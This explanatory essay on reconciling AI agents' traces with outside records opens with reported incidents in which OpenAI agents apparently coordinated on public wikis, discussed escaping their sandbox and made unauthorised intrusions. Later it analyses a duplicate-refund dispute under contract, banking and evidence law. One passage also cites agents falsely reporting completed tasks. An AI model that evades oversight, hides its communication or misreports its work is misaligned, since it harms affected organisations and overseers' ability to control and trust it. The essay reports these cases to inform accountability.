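Four outside researchers linked posts on a public wiki to OpenAI's agents in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) discussed their findings on September 4 in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The researchers had pieced together posts by agents using 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Their evidence included repeated visits to the wiki by OpenAI employees after the episode. The visits were only circumstantial evidence,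 but OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

Other people then searched for the same names and phrases elsewhere. One researcher gave the published data to his own AI agent, and his group told Axios that it had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reports that another researcher, Andrew Yoon, identified 18 previously undisclosed sites that agents had used between May and July. The two lists may overlap, so adding them could count some sites twice.

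A rare username that appears on two obscure websites is good evidence of a connection, but anyone could have copied the names after the researchers published them. The websites' edit histories could show whether a post predates that publication. To confirm who wrote the post, OpenAI would have to find the same text in a transcript from the same date. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes OpenAI as saying that its review is still under way and prioritises cases with more serious effects on other organisations.

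### Comparing the incidents

| Incident | First known sign | Time to connect the two sides | What reconciliation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security monitoring | Four days after its public disclosure | A way to exchange stolen credentials, server names and account names |
| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic's transcripts | Three to four months for the earliest | Network logs from the test machines, and the affected organisations' access logs |
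| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic's transcripts | About seven months | A complete list of tests with internet access |
| Services Australia | Known to OpenAI in August | Twelve weeks until notification | Prompt notice, and an access log that still covered June 18 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own network monitoring | Three days until the alarm, then minutes | Monitoring of the transcripts during the test |
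| DSEwiki | Pages that the moderator deleted in June | About eleven weeks until outsiders made the link public | The wiki's edit history and OpenAI's transcripts |

Outside records and operators' transcripts each revealed actions that the other side had missed. Hugging Face detected an intrusion that OpenAI's staff hadn't recognised from their own alerts, while Anthropic found intrusions that the affected organisations hadn't noticed. The UK institute made the fastest match, probably because it held both the network records and the transcripts and didn't need another organisation's help.

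Nobody can tell from these incidents how often each kind of record fails, because the list includes only incidents that someone noticed and made public. In many cases, companies decide for themselves what to disclose.

A shop also can't use these incidents to estimate how often its refund agent, in ordinary use, will do something that its trace doesn't show. The UK institute found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006, or about 0.004%. The two reviews covered different tests and counted different things. Both also involved models running without some safeguards that customers normally get, often with instructions to attack a system.

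## Which record governs in a dispute

Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July intrusion to OpenAI's agents within a day of comparing their evidence. Parties cooperate less in disputes over money, because each side gains if its own record is accepted.

Suppose the customer with the cracked teapot paid $100 for the whole order and was due $40 back. The shop's trace shows one refund call and one successful reply. The processor's ledger shows two $40 refunds on the same charge, a few seconds apart. The customer won't return the extra $40, so the shop asks the processor to cover it. The processor answers that it followed the instructions the shop's software sent.

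Two explanations fit both records. The shop's refund server may have sent a second request with a new key and not reported it to the framework or the model. Or the processor may have received one request and carried it out twice. The trace and the ledger would look the same either way, so deciding which record to trust doesn't settle who should pay.

### The case for and against each record

The processor's ledger is the best evidence of what happened to the money. Banks and card networks move funds based on the same transactions, so a false entry is likely to cause a mismatch elsewhere. Here the ledger correctly shows that the customer received $80. But the processor is a party to the dispute, and its ledger doesn't show whether the shop wanted the second refund. If the ledger governed every question, the shop would lose even when the processor made the mistake.

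A faulty agent has less influence over the gateway log than over the trace, but the shop owns the gateway, so the processor has little reason to trust the log. In this dispute, the log also couldn't show a second request that the refund server sent by itself.

The trace is the best record of what the agent was trying to do. It links the refund to the customer's complaint, the order and any approval, which helps show that the shop meant to pay $40. But the shop's own software writes the trace and may record several attempts as one call. Letting the trace govern would also reward operators for logging less, since the processor would be responsible for any refund missing from the trace.

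A jointly signed record would contain an entry only after both sides had signed it, so neither could later change or deny it. But records often diverge because a message got lost, and a lost message can also leave a signature missing. In this dispute, the first refund might have both signatures and the second only the processor's, so the joint record would leave out the refund that the parties are arguing about.

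The parties could instead use a different record for each question. The shop's approval record shows what the shop authorised, one refund of $40. Comparing the processor's log of incoming requests with the refund server's log of outgoing ones shows how many requests the shop sent. The ledger shows the effect, two refunds. If the processor received two requests with different keys, the shop's software caused the duplicate, but if it received only one, the processor caused it.

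| Governing record | Who bears the extra $40 if the shop's software asked twice | Who bears it if the processor paid twice on one request |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's ledger | Shop | Shop |
| Gateway log | Processor | Processor |
| Trace | Processor | Processor |
| Jointly signed record | Processor | Processor |
| A record for each question | Shop | Processor |

Only the last approach puts the loss on the right party in both cases. It needs more records than the other approaches, and any of those records may be missing or wrong. If the refund server logged one outgoing request and the processor logged two incoming ones, the parties still disagree, but about a much narrower question.

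Signed requests would help here. If the refund server signs each request, including its idempotency key, with a private key that only the shop holds, the processor can prove that the server made a second request by producing another signed message with a different idempotency key. A copy of the first message wouldn't count as a second request, because the processor should have recognised the repeated key.

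### Clauses that make one party's record conclusive

A court normally starts with the contract, then checks whether a statute overrides it or fills a gap, and weighs the competing records only if neither resolves the dispute. Some contracts contain a conclusive-evidence clause, in which the parties agree that one party's statement will settle a fact.

English courts have long enforced such clauses. In *Bache and Co (London) Ltd v Banque Vernes et Commerciale de Paris* (1973), London commodity brokers had a guarantee from the bankers of a French trading company. The guarantee required the bankers to pay whatever amount the brokers' notice of default stated, and made that notice conclusive between them. The Court of Appeal held that the arrangement was not contrary to public policy.

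A contract clause may decide who must pay first without settling who is right. The UK Supreme Court took this approach, which it called "pay now, argue later", in a dispute between the retailer Blacks and its landlord, described in Morgan Lewis' *Manifest error narrow howler interpretation maintained by UK Supreme Court* (2023). The landlord's certificate of the service charge was conclusive unless it contained a manifest or mathematical error or involved fraud. Blacks had to pay the certified sum but could sue later for anything the landlord had improperly charged.

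"Manifest error" is a narrow exception. According to Morgan Lewis, an earlier English judgment defined it as an error that is obvious or easy to demonstrate, although the exact meaning depends on the contract. A ledger entry for a $4,000 refund on a $100 charge would probably qualify. A second $40 refund on the same charge might not, because a customer can return two items.

The parties also need to say what the record is conclusive about. In *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd*, the English appeal judge Males (2021) considered a sale of fuel oil that an independent inspector had certified at the loading port. The email confirming the deal made the certificate binding except for fraud or manifest error, but the general terms made it conclusive only "for invoicing purposes". The buyer sought damages because the oil failed to meet the specification on arrival. The court rejected the buyer's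 arguments, according to EGA Legal's *Certainty in international trade preserved buyers headache turns into migraine*. The buyer had at least agreed to an inspector acceptable to both sides, whereas a processor's ledger comes from only one side.

Conventus Law (2016) reports a Singapore case about two narrower clauses. One let the bank ABN treat a report as approved if the client didn't notify it of an error within one business day. The other made ABN's certificates of "a rate or amount" conclusive. At an early stage, an assistant registrar decided that neither clause was broad enough to stop the client from disputing its legal liability. By the same reasoning, a clause that makes the processor's figures conclusive might establish that the processor paid out $80, but not that the shop must bear all of it.

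Misconduct by the record-keeper's staff can also defeat a clause. Booysen's *Verification and Conclusive Evidence Clauses and Fraud by a Bank Employee* discusses *Jiang Ou v EFG Bank*, in which the Singapore High Court ruled against a bank that relied on such a clause.

### When a customer must check a statement

US law often limits how long a bank's customer can challenge an entry. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law on commercial transactions that states enact with some variations, and its section 4-406 covers cheques and similar items. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration*, the customer must examine each statement reasonably promptly and report forged signatures and altered items that the statement should have revealed.

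A customer who fails to do this can lose the claim if the failure caused the bank a loss. The customer also loses claims for later forgeries by the same person, once a reasonable period of up to 30 days for checking the statement has passed. If the bank's carelessness contributed substantially to the loss, the bank and the customer share it. After a year, the customer can't bring the claim, however careless the bank was.

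Banks have tried to shorten that year by contract. *Clemente Bros. Contr. Corp. v Hafner-Milazzo* (Lippman, 2014) involved a construction company whose bookkeeper had stolen about $386,000 over two years, partly with forged cheques. The company had agreed that statements would be "correct for all purposes" unless it objected within 14 days. New York's highest court enforced the deadline for the cheques because the company had many employees, moved large sums and had accepted the term in a formal resolution.

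The court limited its ruling to companies that are financially sophisticated or can afford professional advice. It warned that 14 days might be unreasonable for small family businesses and individual consumers. One judge dissented in part, objecting that the bank had used boilerplate to do away with the statutory year.

The bank also had to show that it had given the company enough information to find the forgeries. It had mailed copies of the cheques each month but offered no evidence that it had sent copies of the forged requests to draw on the company's credit line, so the court refused at that stage to give the bank judgment on the claims about those requests. An agent's operator could make a similar argument if a processor's statement gave only totals and the processor withheld its log of incoming requests.

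The same court had decided the other way on bank transfers. In *Regatos v North Fork Bank* (Rosenblatt, 2005), a bank had transferred $600,000 out of a customer's account without authority. The contract gave him 15 days to object, but the bank held his statements until he asked for them, so he discovered the transfers four months after the last one. He reported them the same day and got his money back with interest.

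UCC section 4A-505 gives a customer one year after notification to object to an unauthorised transfer. In Rosenblatt, the court held that a contract can't shorten this period, because a neighbouring section forbids banks to vary their duty to refund such transfers. The year begins only when the customer receives notice, even if the customer has agreed that the bank may hold the mail. By that reasoning, listing a transfer on a dashboard that nobody has opened wouldn't begin the year.

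The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4A-205* is the closest rule to the duplicate refund case. It covers payment orders sent to the wrong recipient, for too much money, or twice by mistake. The sender doesn't have to pay for a duplicate if the parties used a security procedure to detect errors, the sender followed it, and the bank would have caught the error by following it too. The bank can then try to recover the money from the recipient. After the bank notifies the sender, the sender has a reasonable time, up to 90 days, to find and report the error. If the sender reports it late, it is liable for any loss the bank proves the delay caused.

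An agreed rule for idempotency keys could plausibly count as such a procedure. If the shop's agent paid a supplier by bank transfer and resent the order with the original key, the bank should have caught the duplicate. If the shop's software used a new key, the shop didn't follow the procedure and would bear the loss. The section covers only orders to banks, so card refunds through a processor will usually depend on the processor's contract and the card network's rules.

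### Error claims by consumers

Consumers get more protection under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts. The shop couldn't use it for its business account, but a customer could use it if a shopping agent bought one teapot and the customer's debit card statement showed two charges.

According to Benton's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (2025), the customer has 60 days after the bank sends the statement to report the error, orally or in writing. The bank must normally finish its investigation within 10 business days. It can take 45 calendar days if it gives the customer a provisional credit in the meantime, and 90 days for purchases with a debit card. If the customer claims that a transfer was unauthorised, the bank has to prove that it was authorised.

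In these investigations, CFPB's *Procedures for resolving errors* requires the bank to look beyond the payment instruction to other relevant information in its own records, such as the account's recent history. For a purchase at a merchant's terminal, a category that includes mail and telephone orders, the bank must also verify the information it received, for example by asking for the sales receipt.

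These rules don't settle whether a customer who gives an agent a card number has authorised everything the agent buys. The definition of an unauthorised transfer generally excludes one made by a person to whom the consumer gave a card or other means of access, but regulators wrote it with people in mind. A bank could argue that the customer authorised every purchase, while the customer could answer that the agent had permission to buy only one teapot. A signed mandate with a spending limit would help settle the dispute.

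| Rule | Errors it covers | Time to object | Effect of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCC 4-406 | Forged signatures and altered items | One year at most, with earlier reporting duties | The customer loses the claim |
| UCC 4A-505 | Debits for bank transfers in the customer's name | One year after notification | The customer can't contest the debit |
| UCC 4A-205 | Payment orders that are wrong or duplicated | A reasonable time, at most 90 days after notification | The sender is liable for the loss the bank proves |
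| Regulation E | Unauthorised or incorrect electronic transfers and related errors | 60 days after the statement | The bank needn't follow this procedure, though limits on the consumer's liability still apply |

These deadlines only limit who can challenge the bank's record and when, and don't make the record accurate. The gateway's log entries can also expire before a deadline does, so an operator could still have a claim but no longer have the evidence for it.

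### Mistakes by people and mistakes by agents

Most US states have also enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts and records. It attributes an automated program's acts to the person who uses it. Under the act, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviews their actions. The shop therefore couldn't avoid a refund merely because no employee had reviewed it.

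Section 10 determines who bears the consequences of some errors in electronic messages. Its first rule, as given in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, applies when the parties agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party followed the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it, the party that followed it may avoid the effect of the faulty message. An agreement to reject repeated idempotency keys might qualify as such a procedure, but courts would have to test that interpretation.

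The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated program. Suppose a customer types 10 instead of 1 when ordering a teapot from a shop's agent, and the agent offers no chance to correct the order. The customer can cancel the effect of the mistake by reporting it promptly, returning or disposing of the goods as instructed, and not benefiting from them. A confirmation screen would normally remove this right, because it lets the customer spot the error.

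An agent's operator gets no such protection. If the refund agent enters 40 cents instead of $40, the official comments treat this as a system error. The first rule may then apply. If it doesn't, the parties have to rely on their contract and the general law of mistake. UETA therefore leaves businesses responsible for most of their agents' mistakes. Contracts can't change the protection it gives individuals for their own mistakes.

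### Getting the records admitted as evidence

If neither the contract nor a statute settles the dispute, a court has to weigh the records. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence first determine whether the court can consider the records, but the rules don't rank a ledger above a trace.

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but Rule 803(6) allows business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its information, at about the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of regular activity and made such records routinely. The other side can still get the record excluded by showing that its source or the way the business prepared it is untrustworthy.

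Entries that software creates automatically often fall outside the hearsay rule, because hearsay requires a statement by a person. An agent's final report is harder to classify because, although a program writes it, it reads like a person's account of events and can be false in the same ways. Even if the court admitted the report, the other side could cite published rates of how often agents falsely claim to have completed tasks to argue that it deserves little weight.

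Rule 901 requires enough evidence to support a finding that a record is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can describe the system that produced the record and show that it gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify records from an electronic system in writing, and Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file, usually by showing that the hashes match. Either certificate can replace a witness if the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. A shop could use these rules to show that its trace is a true copy of what the framework wrote, but the framework may still have recorded the wrong thing.

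Some lawyers have proposed abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) because its wording confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that an October 2025 memo for the federal rules committee warned of unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence. A gateway log might count as such evidence.

The committee has also considered a new Rule 707 for AI-generated evidence. It would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses when a party offers a machine's output in place of an expert's opinion. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In May, the committee decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's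 *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on it for this autumn. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, since the rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis.

Rule 707 would probably not affect an ordinary ledger, which only lists transactions. It could matter when a party uses a language model to match two logs and offers as evidence the model's finding that a refund was fabricated. That finding looks much more like an opinion, and the other side would want to know the model's error rate.

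### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office prosecutions show the danger of a court starting out by trusting the institution's system. Until 2000, section 69 of England's Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred computer evidence unless the prosecution could show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, the Post Office complained that cases might fail on technical grounds. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repeal, and Parliament agreed.

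Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the effect as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, using evidence from the faulty Horizon system.

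The presumption looks reasonable for a single calculation on a well-tested machine, but in the Horizon cases it put the burden on people who couldn't examine the system. Branch operators saw only a shortfall on a screen, while the Post Office and its supplier held the error reports and underlying logs. The operators also had no outside record that could show whether the missing money had ever existed.

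Ministry of Justice officials have suggested that changing the presumption might not have prevented the miscarriages of justice. According to BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, the ministry attributed them to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and worried that extra proof requirements could slow down ordinary cases. The point about disclosure is fair, since a defendant with the full error logs could have rebutted the presumption. But an institution that has to prove its system reliable also has a reason to search and produce those logs.

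In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described it as current law after the consultation, and Parliament does not appear to have replaced it since. The consultation concerns criminal cases, so any reform might not change how a civil court treats a payment processor's ledger.

Like the Post Office, the processor in the $40 dispute has information the other side lacks. It wrote the ledger, holds the log of incoming requests and knows about any recent faults. If the ledger counted as correct until the shop disproved it, the shop would need that information to do so. The same problem arises when a shop relies on its own trace against a customer, who has only the agent's message and a bank statement.

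### Presumptions and logging duties in the EU

Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a qualified electronic timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data haven't changed since. "Qualified" means that the timestamp comes from an independent, supervised provider that meets the regulation's requirements and has official approval. Courts can't reject other timestamps merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but those timestamps don't carry the presumption.

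Article 43 creates similar presumptions for qualified registered delivery, an electronic counterpart to registered mail. The law presumes that the identified sender sent the data, that the identified recipient received them, that the data are intact and that the recorded times are accurate. A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries carry a presumption of integrity and correct chronological order.

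All these presumptions concern a record's origin, timing or integrity. If the trace falsely lists one refund and the shop timestamps the trace on Tuesday evening, the law presumes that the false list existed then. The timestamp can still help the shop show that it didn't edit the trace after the dispute began. Registered delivery could prove that the shop sent its objection before the deadline.

The EU's AI Act requires logs but doesn't determine which one governs when they conflict. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of automatically recording events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Act doesn't require providers or deployers to obtain a counterparty's records or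 reconcile them with their own.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that refunds teapots would probably not be high-risk under either category, so its operator has to choose a retention period.

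### Where precedent is missing

No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI agent's trace or a service's ledger should prevail when they conflict. The best-known decisions on automated systems concern other questions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice, but the passenger had a screenshot and nobody disputed what the chatbot had written.

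In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange reversed trades that trading software on the exchange had made the day before at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal held the exchange to its terms, which made completed trades irreversible. Both sides agreed on which trades had taken place, so the court didn't have to choose between their records. But the decision suggests that a service can't correct its ledger however it likes, even after an obvious malfunction.

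Visa and Mastercard also do not appear to have published a rule on which record prevails when an agent's trace conflicts with a processor's ledger. Their agent schemes help to identify agents and authorise purchases. A dispute after payment would normally go through the ordinary chargeback process, with its existing categories and deadlines. Until a more specific rule or precedent exists, the contract is the main place to settle the question.

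### Terms to put in the contract

The shop and the processor can name a record for each question and say who must produce it.

| Question | Named record | Who must produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the shop authorise the refund? | Approval record with the order, amount and limit | Shop |
| How many times did the shop ask? | Signed requests, with their idempotency keys | Processor |
| Did money move, and when? | Ledger, including later changes of status | Processor |
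| What did the agent tell the customer? | Final report as the customer received it | Shop |

A small shop may be unable to change a large processor's standard terms, but it can ask which request records it can export and put the remaining terms in its contract with the company that supplies the agent.

The contract should limit what each record proves. For example, it could say, "The ledger is evidence that the processor issued a refund, but not that the shop authorised or requested it." The parties should also decide whether a record is conclusive or stands only until someone disproves it. The second option is safer while agents and their logs are still changing quickly. If the processor insists on a conclusive ledger, the shop should seek exceptions for fraud, manifest error and any period for which the processor can't supply its request log.

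For small sums, paying first and settling the dispute later may be cheaper than a long investigation. The contract could require the processor to credit disputed refunds below $100 within ten business days and let it reclaim the money if its request log shows that the shop asked for the refund twice. This rule would borrow the provisional credit from Regulation E.

The notice period should start when the shop receives enough detail to identify the error, including the refund ID, the time and the key. A notification that lists only a daily total shouldn't start it. A 14-day period would be too short because a card refund can fail a month after the processor creates it. Sixty days would cover most late failures, and each later change of status should start a new period. The shop should be able to object without first accepting the disputed figure.

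Each party should keep the named records for longer than the notice period. Thirteen months would cover a one-year notice period with a month to spare. Once either party gives notice of a dispute, neither should delete anything relevant. A processor that stops honouring a key after 24 hours should still keep that key in its log, so it can later show whether two requests had the same one.

The shop needs to be able to read the other side's records, so the contract should give it a complete export in a documented format within, say, five business days. Access should continue if the contract ends or either company fails. Synapse's partner bank, for example, could no longer see customers' balances just as the dispute became urgent. If another company runs the agent, the shop should receive a daily copy of the trace with a qualified timestamp, so that the company can't change the trace unnoticed.

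Each party should carry the burden of proof on questions its own records ought to answer. The processor would have to prove it received two requests, and the shop would have to prove what it had authorised. If a party can't produce a named record, the contract can require the decision-maker to assume the record would have supported the other side. In the $40 dispute, a processor without its request log would then have to cover the second refund.

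The shop shouldn't use the same approach to make its trace conclusive against customers. Under EU law, a contract term may be unfair if it unduly restricts a consumer's evidence or shifts the burden of proof onto the consumer. If the agent told a customer it had refunded $40 but the ledger has no such refund, the shop should pay the $40 it owes and work out with its suppliers who was at fault.
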